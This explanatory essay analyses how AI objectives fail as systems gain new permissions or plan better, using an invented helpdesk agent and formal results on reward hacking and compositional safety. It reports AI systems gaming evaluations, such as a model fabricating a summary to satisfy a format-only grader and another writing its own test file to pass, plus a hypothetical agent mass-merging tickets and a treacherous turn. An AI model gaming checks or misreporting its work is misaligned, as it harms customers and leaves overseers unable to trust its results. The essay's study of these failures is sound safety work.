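# New actions and newly discovered uses of old ones: two ways a more capable AI system outgrows its objective

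## Two ways a system's options can grow

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts, for instance by controlling a robot arm or operating software, usually works toward an *objective*, a score or test that its designers use to tell good results from bad ones. Examples are the points in a video game, the number of software tests a program passes, and the ratings people give the system's answers. Designers can apply the objective during training, when an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common, or state it in the instructions for a single task. Problems arise when the system finds a way to score well that the designers would have ruled out had they thought of it. This can happen because somebody has given the system something new to act with, such as a tool, a permission or a larger budget, or only because the system has become better at planning.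 The results can look the same from outside, but the system's *deployers*, the people who put it to use, need to respond differently in each case.

### Objectives and how they fail

Designers seldom optimize a system for exactly what they want, because that is often hard to measure. They use a substitute score, the *proxy reward*, in place of the *true reward*, which measures what they want. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a recommender system whose engineers want to improve users' well-being but, because that is hard to measure, have the system maximize clicks or watch time. The paper notes that YouTube's emphasis on watch time came at the expense of user satisfaction. Current language models are also trained on a proxy. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, nobody observes the true reward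 for these models, and developers train on a substitute built from human annotations, labels from other AI systems or programs that check answers.

A *specification failure* occurs when a system scores well on its stated objective but produces something its designers did not want. Researchers also call this "reward hacking" or "specification gaming", with small differences in scope. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robotics task in which the designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The system flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face and was much easier than stacking. The fault lay in the reward, not the learning algorithm.

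Language models fail in the same way. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as specification gaming if it scores highly under some evaluation but developers or users did not intend it. In one test, the model had to complete a batch of written tasks, but the file for one of them was empty. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of an article that did not exist. In *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 failed to compile the database program SQLite and then wrote its own test file in order to pass.

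A flawed proxy can nevertheless do no harm for a long time, depending on the strategies the system has to choose from. A *strategy* (or *policy*) is a rule that fixes which action to take in each situation. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. If the owner rewards the robot only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 and is worth 2. The proxy ranks these two strategies in the wrong order, and the paper calls a proxy *hackable* when such a pair exists. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such pair exists, although the reward still leaves out the kitchen. The definition is relative to a set of strategies. The attic-only reward is harmless for a robot that can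 reach only the attic, since its choice is between cleaning the attic and cleaning nothing, but the reward becomes hackable once the robot can also reach the bedroom and kitchen.

Giving a system more strategies to choose from can turn a good optimum (the strategy with the highest proxy score) into a bad one, even if the objective does not change. The highest available proxy score can only rise or stay the same, but the true reward of the strategy that achieves it can fall as far as the gap between the two measures allows.

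The designers may have had no warning of that gap. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy by how well it tracks the true reward over some baseline behaviour, so the two can diverge arbitrarily in situations that the baseline rarely or never reaches. A search for high scores can lead into those situations, and a better search gets further. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate unwanted solution that a poorer algorithm misses, so that the poorer one ends up closer to what the designers meant. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also describe a danger that comes with competence, using the example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. An agent that does nothing leaves the grid as it was, and one that acts at random may cause some hiccups. But an agent would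 need considerable skill even to write a change that the staff would accept, let alone to do serious damage.

### An invented helpdesk agent

This example and its numbers are invented. A company puts an AI agent on its helpdesk. The queue holds ten tickets (customers' requests for help) about ten unrelated problems, and the agent has time to answer four of them in a shift. It can answer a ticket, merge several tickets into one, or close a ticket. The proxy reward, which the company uses to score the agent, is the number of tickets that leave the queue. The true reward is the value the company would put on the shift if it knew how every customer had fared, with a point for each problem solved and deductions for any damage. At first the agent answers four tickets, as everybody expected, and earns a proxy reward of 4 and a true reward of +4.

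The company allowed merging because it helps with duplicate requests. The helpdesk software maker Zendesk gives the example of one customer who sends two requests about the same issue. Suppose the company replaces the model behind the agent with a better planner and changes nothing else. The new version merges all ten unrelated tickets into one and closes it. Nine tickets leave the queue through the merge and the last through the closing, so the score is 10. No customer has an answer, and ten histories are mixed together in one closed ticket. The staff can't undo the merge, at least in Zendesk's software. The company would value this shift at −6.

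A *granted action* is one that the deployer has made possible through an actuator (a part that moves things, such as a motor), a tool, a permission or a resource. A *discovered use* is a strategy made only of granted actions that neither the system nor its predecessors had found before.

Suppose the company lets the earlier agent, which has not thought of merging unrelated tickets, email customers, perhaps to ask for missing details. The agent emails all ten customers to ask them to withdraw their tickets, and nine do. This scores 9 but is worth −5, because nine people have given up on problems they still have. Emailing is a *new action*, a granted action that was not available before. Without it, the agent could not have done this, however well it planned.

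The two changes can also arrive together, which gives four cases.

| | Can answer, merge and close | Can also email customers |
|---|---|---|
| Has not found the mass merge | Answers four tickets: scores 4, worth +4 | Asks for withdrawals: scores 9, worth −5 |
| Has found the mass merge | Merges all ten: scores 10, worth −6 | Merges all ten: scores 10, worth −6 |

The two failures call for quite different repairs. The company can revoke the email permission and return to where it was the week before, since the helpdesk had managed without it. It also had an obvious occasion to think about the risk, when somebody proposed granting the permission. It had no such occasion before the mass merge, because nobody at the company decided anything about merging.

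The company could take away the agent's ability to merge tickets. In Zoho's *Merging Tickets*, a help page for another real product, merging is a separate permission that a user may or may not hold. But without merging, real duplicates stay in the queue, and someone has to deal with the same complaint twice. Zoho also limits each merge to five tickets, but that limit would not protect the invented company, because the agent could still clear ten tickets with two merges of five and two closings. A rule against merging different customers' tickets would stop this particular trick if the company thinks of it before the agent finds it.

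In two more awkward cases in the table, the agent has found the mass merge and can also send email. Removing its email permission changes nothing, because it was not using email. Removing its ability to merge instead makes it switch to its next best strategy, the withdrawal emails, at −5.

The email permission is easy to withdraw now because the company's work does not yet depend on it. If staff and customers come to rely on the agent's emails over the next year, that permission may become as hard to withdraw as the permission to merge.

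### Terms for the two kinds of growth

The *executable set* contains every strategy that the granted actions make physically possible. The *findable set* contains the executable strategies that a system with a given planning ability can find. *Planning ability* is how well the system searches for strategies, and it can come from training, model size or thinking time. The mass merge was in the executable set from the agent's first day but entered the findable set only when the agent got a better planner. The withdrawal emails entered both sets when the company granted the permission, because even the weaker planner could think of them.

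An agent may be physically able to take actions it isn't allowed to take. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can technically do from its assigned role and its granted authority, and places enforcement outside the model. If the company instructs the agent to "merge only duplicates", the agent can still carry out the mass merge. A *permission gate*, a rule enforced outside the system that allows or refuses an action, can make the mass merge impossible. A *sandbox* is a closed computing environment meant to limit what a program can reach. One containing only the helpdesk software would keep the agent away from email but wouldn't prevent the mass merge, because merging happens inside the helpdesk software, where the agent has to work.

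Some of the literature treats both kinds of growth as one. Pan and colleagues use "optimization power" for the range of strategies an agent can effectively search, and they count model size, training time, the available actions and the quality of the agent's observations toward it. *Context disaster*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, mentions two sources of new options, greater intelligence and new material capabilities, but discusses their consequences together, under the general point that more options bring more problems.

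*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at the evaluation group Apollo Research, November 2023) draws a sharper division. It defines a system's *affordances* as the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances, and its contextual capabilities are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. For example, a model that has the skill to browse the web but no internet connection has browsing as an absolute capability but not a contextual one. A new action raises contextual capabilities without changing absolute ones, whereas a discovered use typically appears when absolute capabilities rise and affordances stay the same. "Affordance" is a little broader than "granted action" because it also covers opportunities that nobody meant to provide,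 such as those that arise when someone steals a model and runs it elsewhere.

A newly discovered use of an old action is not always bad. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the late 2025 announcement of a language model, describes a test in which a simulated airline customer wanted to change a basic economy booking. The airline's policy did not allow that, and the makers of the test expected the model to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 instead planned to upgrade the cabin, which the policy did allow, and then change the flights. Like the mass merge, this solution combined two permitted steps in an order nobody had planned for. It was not a specification failure, because the test marked it as wrong. Anthropic considers the solution legitimate but concedes that in other settings a clever way around an intended constraint could count as reward hacking.

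The same announcement shows why a study needs to test a new model and new permissions separately. Along with the model, Anthropic released new tools for longer-running agents and new ways to use its models in Excel and in the Chrome browser. A company that adopted everything at once got a better planner and more actions on the same day. If its agent then began to misbehave, the company could not find the cause by comparing behavior before and after. In the helpdesk table, this is the move from the top left cell to the bottom right. The true reward falls from +4 to −6, and the email permission is the most visible change, but it did not cause the fall, since the new model with the old permissions also gives −6. The old model with the new permissions gives −5, and on that result alone the company would blame the email permission for a failure that came from merging. Comparing published benchmarks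 would not separate the two causes either, because the benchmarks grant different tools. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) sorts them from text-only tests to ones with code execution and persistent memory, and warns that a model that is safe when it can only write text may become unsafe with tools. Anthropic also raised Opus 4.5's score on a research task from 70.48% to 85.30% by adding techniques such as context management and memory around it, so a study that keeps the model fixed but changes the software around it may have changed the planning as well.

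## Formal models of a growing set of strategies

To tell whether a new permission or a better planner caused a failure, we need a model that separates the two. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, put the general argument into symbols in the Arbital article on context disasters, where he called it "more options, more problems". His version does not separate new permissions from better planning, but it is easy to extend to do so.

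### The argument from more options

Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose goal is to make people smile. While it is weak, it can produce smiles only by doing its work well, and its programmers are pleased with it. As it becomes more intelligent and capable, it gets other options, such as giving people heroin, stretching their mouths with steel fingers, or covering every galaxy it can reach with microscopic smiling faces. The goal has not changed, but the strategy that best achieves it would now horrify the programmers.

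In symbols, let V be the value of an outcome by human standards, on a scale where 0 stands for never having run the AI. Let U be the AI's own utility function, the quantity it tries to make as large as possible, which plays the part of the proxy reward. The AI chooses from a narrow set of policies Π₁ at an early time t and from a wider set Π₂ at a later time u. Write π₁ and π₂ for its choices at those times, the policies it expects to yield the most U, and E for an expected value in the eyes of the programmers or of the AI. The problem occurs when three conditions hold:

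- E_prog,t(V | π₁) > 0. At the early time, the programmers expect the AI's policy to do more good than not running it.
- E_AI,t(V | π₁) > 0. The AI expects the same.
- E_AI,u(V | π₂) < 0. At the later time, the AI expects its new policy to leave people worse off than if nobody had run it.

The second condition separates this problem from deception. If the early AI already expects harm while the programmers expect good, Yudkowsky calls the situation a *treacherous turn*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for when an AI behaves well only until nobody can stop it. In the "more options" case, the early AI is not hiding anything. Questioning it would not reveal the danger, because it has not yet thought of the harmful policy or has no means of carrying it out.

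Yudkowsky defines Π as the set of policies that are "tractable for the AI to understand and invent", and he writes that the set would widen if the AI became smarter or if somebody released it from a constrained environment. The notation does not distinguish these two causes, because in both cases Π₁ becomes Π₂ and the inequalities are the same.

The two causes can be separated in the objection he is answering. The philosopher John Danaher summarized it as the idea that engineers could test an AI in a constrained environment before releasing it. Yudkowsky adds a similar idea, in which cautious engineers watch the AI while its abilities are still weak. The first test limits what the AI can do, while the second relies on the AI not yet being able to work out much. An AI that passes the first test may meet new actions on release, but its operators can also choose to keep it in the test environment,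 where they have to worry only about whether it will get better at planning.

### Executable and findable sets

Let A be the set of granted actions and c the system's planning ability. Let Π(A) be the set of strategies the system can execute with those actions, and Π_c(A) the set it can find. To find a strategy, the system has to come up with it and recognize that it would score well. A new action enlarges A, say to B, while the discovery of new uses for old actions comes from a rise in c, say to d. If Yudkowsky's Π₁ is Π_c(A), then his Π₂ could be Π_c(B) if only the actions have changed, Π_d(A) if only the planning ability has, or Π_d(B) if both have.

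A system can carry out only the strategies that its actions allow, however well it plans, so Π_c(A) lies inside Π(A) for every value of c. If a deployer enforces a limit that leaves the system only the actions in A, the deployer can replace the model with a much better planner and every strategy the new model discovers will still lie in Π(A). Limiting A therefore bounds both kinds of growth. Limiting c instead would not, because a new action can put a harmful strategy within reach of a weak planner, as the email permission did at the helpdesk.

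But the cap may be too high to help. Freezing the helpdesk agent's permissions would not have stopped the mass merge. A gate can also shrink Π(A) without removing a whole action, by refusing certain combinations or amounts. Yudkowsky's unfinished article ends with a reminder to himself to discuss whitelisting, which permits only approved behaviour, as a direct remedy for the "more options" problem.

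The cap also depends on the deployer having listed A correctly. If the system can use its permitted actions to switch off the gate, then the actions behind the gate were already in A, and the deployer's list was incomplete. Π(A) depends on the environment as well as on the actions. An update to the helpdesk software could change what a merge does even if the agent's permissions stay the same.

Treating c as a single scale also assumes that a better planner finds every strategy a weaker one does, so that Π_c(A) lies inside Π_d(A) whenever d is higher than c. This may be false of real systems. Skalse and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, often settles on strategies that are not the best even by the proxy, and that the results are often highly random. Two runs of one algorithm could therefore end with different strategies. Better optimization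 can also change behaviour abruptly. In their example, it gave a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah a cartwheeling gait that scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. If the assumption fails, the new model may have lost some of the old model's tricks and gained others, so a list of the old tricks is not a safe starting point for predicting the new ones. The cap still holds, because it requires only that findable strategies are executable.

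### Counting sequences of actions

These sets can grow quickly. If an agent makes ten tool calls in a row and has three kinds to choose from, such as search, read and write, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences. Adding a fourth kind of call raises the number to 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576, about 18 times as many. If the agent instead keeps three kinds but makes twenty calls, there are 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 sequences, 59,049 times the original number. Even thirteen calls with three kinds give 3¹³ = 1,594,323 sequences, more than ten calls with four kinds.

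Additional steps can be either kind of growth. If the deployer's software stops the agent after ten steps, raising that limit gives the agent a new resource and enlarges Π(A). If the agent was always allowed twenty steps but lost track of its plan after ten, the longer sequences were already executable, but only a better planner could use them.

The two kinds of growth also multiply each other. The table shows what the fourth call adds at each maximum length, assuming the agent considers every sequence up to that length.

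| Steps planned | With three calls | With four calls | Added by the fourth call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 16 | 7 |
| 5 | 243 | 1,024 | 781 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,048,576 | 989,527 |
| 20 | 3,486,784,401 | 1,099,511,627,776 | 1,096,024,843,375 |

The new permission adds one option for an agent that plans one step ahead, but nearly a million for an agent that plans ten steps ahead, because the new call can go anywhere in the sequence and combine with every old one. A company that tests a permission with its current model and then upgrades to one that plans further ahead has therefore tested only a small part of what the permission makes possible.

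A different sort of limited planner gives the opposite result. Suppose the agent can examine only 10,000 ten-step sequences, picked at random, and exactly one sequence of the old calls achieves a high score by a trick. With the three old calls, the agent has a 17% chance of finding the trick. Adding a fourth call cuts the chance to less than 1%, because there are many more possible sequences. So although Π(B) always contains Π(A), Π_c(B) need not contain Π_c(A), and revoking a useless permission could help an agent find a bad strategy among the permissions it keeps. This is an extreme case, since real planners do not pick at random and a good one would soon learn to ignore a useless call. Still, a new permission may look harmless for a while only because the agent has not learned to use it.

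These figures are larger than the number of useful strategies, because most sequences achieve nothing and many have the same effect. For example, it rarely matters which of two unrelated tickets an agent answers first. Adding a fourth call raises the total to 1,048,576 whether the call pays out money or only reports the time of day.

In other ways the figures are far too low. They leave out the content of each call, such as the text of an email, and they count only fixed lists of calls, although a real agent reacts to the results it gets. If every call has two possible results, an agent with three calls and ten steps may have to choose its next call in 1,023 different circumstances. That makes 3¹⁰²³ strategies, a number with 489 digits. The totals also depend on what one counts as a single action. They are a guide to how quickly the sets grow, but the danger depends on whether any high-scoring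 strategy is harmful.

### When a proxy is safe for a set of strategies

Skalse and colleagues study that relation between score and harm directly. Let J₁(π) be the expected total proxy reward under a policy π, and let J₂(π) be the expected total true reward. They call the proxy hackable on a set of policies Π if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′). Adding policies to Π can make a proxy hackable, but it can't make a hackable proxy unhackable, because that pair of policies stays in the set.

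Two kinds of safe proxy are uninteresting. A *trivial* reward gives every policy in the set the same value, so optimizing it favors neither better nor worse policies. An *equivalent* reward ranks the policies in the same order as the true reward, so optimizing it is as good as optimizing the true one. Skalse and colleagues ask whether a proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent can still be safe. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, all of them reachable, and at least two actions, and that rewards depend only on the current state and action.

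For large sets of policies, the answer is no. A policy can be random, such as one that turns left 30% of the time. Roughly, a set of policies is *open* if any small enough change to the probabilities of a policy in the set gives another policy in the set. Their first theorem states that if a set contains an open set, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are equivalent. The set of all policies that choose based on the current state contains an open set. So do the set of policies whose value is within some margin of the best, however small the margin, and the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in each state. The result therefore still applies if a designer assumes that the agent will be competent or almost predictable.

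This follows from the geometry of a policy's *visit counts*, which are how often the policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later occasions counting for less. The value of a policy is the sum of its visit counts weighted by the rewards. Within an open set of policies, one can change the visit counts slightly in any direction the environment allows. Unless two reward functions agree on every such change, some change will raise the policy's value under the first and lower it under the second.

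The result for finite sets is more encouraging. The second theorem of Skalse and colleagues states that if a finite set contains at least two policies with different visit counts, then for any true reward there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this condition is too weak, and that the visit counts must not all lie on one straight line. The theorem fails, for example, when the set has only two policies, because two points always lie on a line. Any non-trivial reward prefers one of the two policies to the other, so two non-trivial rewards are equivalent if they agree and hackable if they disagree. The correction is minor and does not change the main conclusions.

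The second theorem does not help a designer much as the set grows. It guarantees that some flawed proxy is safe on a given finite set, but not that the designer's proxy is safe or that a safe proxy will stay safe after another policy is added. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an extreme example by proving that a proxy is unhackable on a set of just two policies, one that is optimal for the proxy and a reference policy. The proof is sound, but it does not cover any other policy the system might find.

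Removing an action usually doesn't fix a flawed proxy either. The first theorem makes no assumption about how the environment responds to actions, so it still applies to a robot that loses one of its ten actions, as long as the robot can reach every state. The proxy becomes safe only if it is trivial or equivalent to the true reward on the remaining strategies, as the attic-only reward is for a cleaning robot that can reach only the attic. Limiting A does remove particular disasters, but the proxy and the true reward will generally rank some of the remaining strategies differently. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the set of possible policies or the optimization, which correspond roughly to Π(A) and c.

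All of this concerns whether a bad pair exists, and Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A hackable proxy may never cause trouble, because optimization may never arrive at the wrong member of the pair. Their definition is also symmetric, so it counts strategies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward. A system optimizing the proxy is unlikely to find such strategies if they are complicated. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes will not solve climate change on the way. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability does not determine whether the policy that results from the proxy is beneficial or detrimental. Both members of a badly ordered pair could be excellent. Yudkowsky's inequalities avoid this weakness by comparing the AI's actual choice with not running it at all, but they assume the bad outcome that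 Skalse and colleagues try to derive.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also contains a result about planning further ahead with the same actions. Here the reward is correct and the error lies in the agent's model of how its environment works. The paper calls such a model *exploitable* if it ranks two policies one way while reality ranks them the other way. This is again unavoidable on large sets of policies. But suppose that we tolerate wrong rankings unless the model and reality both have strong preferences, each by more than an amount ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the model's largest error about the probabilities of what happens next. Then no intolerable pair exists, on any set of policies, as long as the agent's effective planning horizon (roughly, how many steps ahead count for it) is at most

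H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With ε = 1 and a model error of 1%, H is 11 steps. With an error of 0.01%, H is 101 steps, so planning about ten times further requires a model a hundred times more accurate. An agent that plans further ahead with the same actions and the same model can therefore make worse mistakes. Better planners may well have more accurate models too, which would counter this effect. The guarantee also does not cover a flawed reward. The helpdesk agent understood what a merge would do to the queue, and only the score was wrong.

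### Permissions that are safe one at a time

Checking each new action separately can miss what the actions allow together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalizes this point. The paper is a preprint by Cosimo Spera, who works at the company Minerva CQ, and its methods are the subject of a provisional patent. The model consists of a list of capabilities and a list of rules, each stating that certain capabilities together produce another. The *closure* of a set of capabilities is the set plus everything that can be obtained from it by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Some capabilities are forbidden, and a set is safe if its closure contains none of them.

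The theorem is that two safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union. The proof uses three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and the rule that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ can't reach f, but two agents with one each can reach it together. Suppose one agent can read confidential customer files and another can send email to outsiders. Neither can leak the files alone, but they can if they cooperate, and so can a single agent that receives the two permissions in different months from different managers.

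The result depends on rules with more than one precondition. If every rule had a single precondition, two sets together could reach only what one of them could already reach alone, so separate checks would be enough. Spera looked for such joint requirements in 900 recorded or constructed tool-use tasks from two public benchmarks and found them in 42.6%. He identified many of them with an automatic rule, which he checked against human labels on a sample. Results from two further benchmarks were still pending. The figure suggests that joint requirements are common in work with tools, but it does not show how often they lead to anything forbidden, and Spera does not claim that any real incident arose this way.

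The theorem is mathematically slight, and Spera presents it that way. He notes that security researchers have spent decades studying how combined privileges lead to unauthorized access. His follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), shows that his model is equivalent to a simple fragment of Datalog, a database query language, and describes the underlying link between such rules and formal logic as classical.

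The first paper's own example refutes Spera's claim that capabilities have diminishing returns, meaning that a new one adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller one. In that example, u₂ adds only itself to an agent that has nothing, but adds both itself and f to an agent that has u₁. Returns can increase when there are joint requirements, so a permission that added little for one agent may add a great deal for another. The paper's guarantee for acquiring capabilities greedily, always taking the one that adds most, depends on the refuted claim and so fails too.

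For a deployer, the practical advice is to check each proposed permission together with everything the agent and its collaborators already hold. This takes little computation in Spera's model, because the time needed to compute a closure is proportional to the size of the rule list. It is also easy to check whether an unsafe set is minimal, meaning that removing any one member would make it safe, although Spera claims this is hard. The check needs only one closure for the whole set and one for each version with a member removed. Listing every minimal unsafe set in advance can still take a long time, since there may be a great many.

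The model has no objective and no limit on search, so it is not a model of planning. Because it counts everything reachable as reached, its closure is closer to what an agent could execute than to what it could find. If the rules are complete, a set of capabilities that passes the safety check is safe for any planner, but a set that fails may be harmless if the agent is too weak to combine its capabilities.

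Spera also assumes that an agent never loses a capability once it has it. This exaggerates the danger where a permission expires, or where a gate lets an agent read the files or send email but never both in one session. The model also requires someone to describe each harm as a capability. At the helpdesk, merging tickets had to be allowed, so the model would not flag the mass merge unless "merge unrelated tickets" was listed as a forbidden capability.

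The most demanding assumption is that the rules are known. A discovered use is typically a rule that nobody wrote down, such as "merging and closing together empty the queue". Spera's framework can represent the discovery as a new rule added while the agent's capabilities stay the same, and quickly check whether the configuration is still safe. But someone has to know the rule before adding it, and the agent may be the first to find it.

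## When a discovered use counts as a new action

The helpdesk company would say that its agent found a new use for two old permissions, merging and closing. A critic could answer that the agent now has an action it lacked the week before, "merge and close everything". Both descriptions fit the same log of tool calls. If choosing between them is only a matter of wording, then the difference between a discovered use and a new action is too, and a study could not measure it.

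The objection is hardest to answer at the extremes. If we describe actions coarsely enough, every discovery is a new action, since somebody can always invent a name for whatever the agent did. If we describe them finely enough, no permission ever adds an action. A language model connected to an email program still only produces text, and only the surrounding software treats that text differently. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin take roughly this view, identifying a language model with the function that takes in a list of tokens (word fragments) and scores every candidate for the next one. They count everything else, including any outside system that runs the code the model writes, as background conditions. On that description, the helpdesk agent's model could do the same things before and after the agent got email.

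Philosophy has no standard list of basic actions. Many philosophers explain abilities through conditionals, such as "she would do it if she tried". Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, object that the best recent accounts of this kind take the ability to perform basic actions for granted. Anyone who wants to count an AI system's actions therefore has to decide what counts as one action and justify that decision.

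### Counting by what the deployer can withdraw

Deployers need to know what they can take back, which is one good reason to count as an action whatever they separately grant and can separately withdraw. On this view, merging is one action if the helpdesk software has a switch for it, and emailing is another. "Merge and close everything" is not an action, because nobody can switch it off and leave merging and closing as they were. If the company installs a gate that refuses merges across different customers, it can then allow or forbid those merges separately, so the number of actions goes up by one.

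A replay gives the same answer without requiring anyone to decide whether the merge and the closing are one action or two. The company can record the new agent's tool calls, restore the helpdesk to its state a week earlier, and send the same calls through the old agent's permissions. The mass merge succeeds, but the withdrawal emails fail at the first message if the old agent had no email access. A replay needs no planner, so it tests only whether a strategy was executable, regardless of whether the old agent could have found it.

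The replay also corrects the count of new actions. Suppose the software maker adds a button that merges and closes all selected tickets at once. The company can grant and withdraw the button, so it would be counted as a new action. But the agent could already do the same thing in two calls, and withdrawing the button would not stop it. The button only makes the strategy easier to find, because it takes one step instead of two. A study that gave an agent such a button would test the agent's search for strategies, even though the list of tools had changed. So a new grant should count as a new action only if it makes something possible that was impossible before.

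The method gives correct but unhelpful answers for a *shell*, a program that runs whatever commands the user types and can start almost any other program on the machine. The deployer grants the shell in one decision, so nearly everything the agent later does with it, from deleting a backup to writing its own mail program, counts as a discovered use. A replay gives the same answer, because the commands would have run on the first day. But the deployer has granted thousands of possible actions at once and can only withdraw them all together. It can regain finer control by adding gates outside the shell, such as a network block on outgoing mail. Two companies can therefore classify the same behavior differently. If one grants email separately and the other grants an open shell, an email to customers uses a new action at the first company and is a discovered use at the second. That seems right,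 since only the first company can stop the emails without giving up anything else, but it means that counts of new actions cannot be compared between companies.

Open web access causes a different problem, because other people keep adding to the web. Suppose a website opens next month that will post a paper letter for anyone who fills in a form. The helpdesk agent could then write to customers by post, even though the company has granted it no new permissions and it is no better at planning. A replay on the web as it was before the site opened would fail, so this is a new action, supplied by a stranger. The company can still block the site, but it will not think to do so if it reviews risks only when somebody asks for a new permission.

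### Having the means without the knowledge

The old helpdesk agent had permission for every step of the mass merge but still would not have carried it out. Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, describes a person in the same predicament. Maisy wants to open a safe but does not know the combination, 448-961-5237. She has the skill and opportunity to dial those numbers, and dialling them would open the safe. Schwarz argues that "Maisy can open the safe" is true on one reading and false on another. She can open it *effectively*, because something she can do would open it, but not *transparently*, because she doesn't know which numbers to dial and so can't open it simply by deciding to.

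Schwarz's other examples partly support the critic. Charley can play the Moonlight Sonata, but he can't set out to play Eddie's favourite piece, because he doesn't know they are the same. In the same way, the old helpdesk agent could merge tickets but couldn't set out to empty the queue by merging them. So the description of an action affects what an agent can find, but not whether the dial turns or the merge goes through.

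A person can also lack the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) compares two trained tennis players of equal skill. One stands at the service line with a ball and racquet, and the other is miles from any court and has neither. Both have the *general* ability to serve, but only the first has the *specific* ability. Giving the second player a racquet and a court is like granting an AI system a new action. Maisy needs only the combination, and a better planner is like a Maisy who can work it out.

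Harding and Sharadin apply such distinctions to AI models. On their account, a model can do something if, under some background conditions, such as a certain wording of the prompt, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt. Calling an output an attempt doesn't imply that the model has a will. They also imagine a perfect content filter that blocks every harmful output of a certain kind. The model keeps its generic ability to produce such outputs but has no *deployment-specific* ability to produce them, and the model and filter together have no ability to produce them at all. Withholding a tool has much the same effect, as with the model that has the skill to browse the web but no internet connection.

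Their account needs care with discovered uses, because "some background conditions" could include being told about the use. If the company had described the mass merge in the old agent's instructions, the old agent would probably have carried it out, but that does not show that it could have thought of the merge itself. Harding and Sharadin discuss a similar problem with a model that is told to output 57 whatever the question, and is then asked for the sum of 23 and 34. It answers correctly, but it would also answer 57 if the first number were 24, so it is not adding. Carrying out the mass merge and finding it are likewise separate abilities, and only a test that leaves the merge out of the instructions measures the second.

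The same method can distinguish a discovery from an accident. An agent that merged all ten tickets because it mistook them for duplicates has not discovered a way to score. The company could tell the agent that merged tickets no longer count and give it a similar queue. An agent that was merging for the score should stop, while one that was mistaken about duplicates should continue. This works best for agents that plan from their instructions, because an agent that learned to merge during training might keep doing it out of habit.

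Harding and Sharadin concede that the boundary between a model and its background is largely a matter of convention. They suggest treating any feature that stays fixed in every evaluation as part of the model. By this rule, if a laboratory always tests its models with a shell, the shell is part of the model, and whatever the shell makes possible looks like the model's own ability. The laboratory could not tell from its tests how much the shell contributed to a failure, because it has never tested a model without one.

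### Discovering acts, consequences and links

Maisy at least knows that the safe has a combination. Her ability is *de dicto* in the terms of *strategy logic*, which describes what players in a game can bring about. *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) explains that players with *de dicto* ability know they have a winning strategy but may not know which one it is, while players with *de re* ability know that a particular strategy will win. The old helpdesk agent was worse off than Maisy, because the idea of clearing the queue by merging had never come up, either for the agent or at the company.

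Economists call this *unawareness*. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) worked out how a decision maker's beliefs should change as awareness grows, and they distinguish three kinds of discovery. The first is a new consequence. Europeans already knew that sexual intercourse could transmit disease, but after the voyages to the New World they learned of syphilis. The second is a new act. In 1942 Enrico Fermi created the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, a new way of producing two familiar things, electricity and explosions. The third is a new link between a known act and a known consequence. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, without knowing that the bowls bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever.

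The bowls are the best match for the mass merge. The company's staff merged tickets every day and knew that a ticket could leave the queue without an answer, but nobody had connected the two facts.

In the model, a *state* specifies the consequence of every act. Two acts and two consequences make 2² = 4 states. Adding a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9, while adding a third act instead raises it to 2³ = 8. Discovering a new link between an existing act and an existing consequence adds no states, but the decision maker then assigns some probability to states they had considered impossible.

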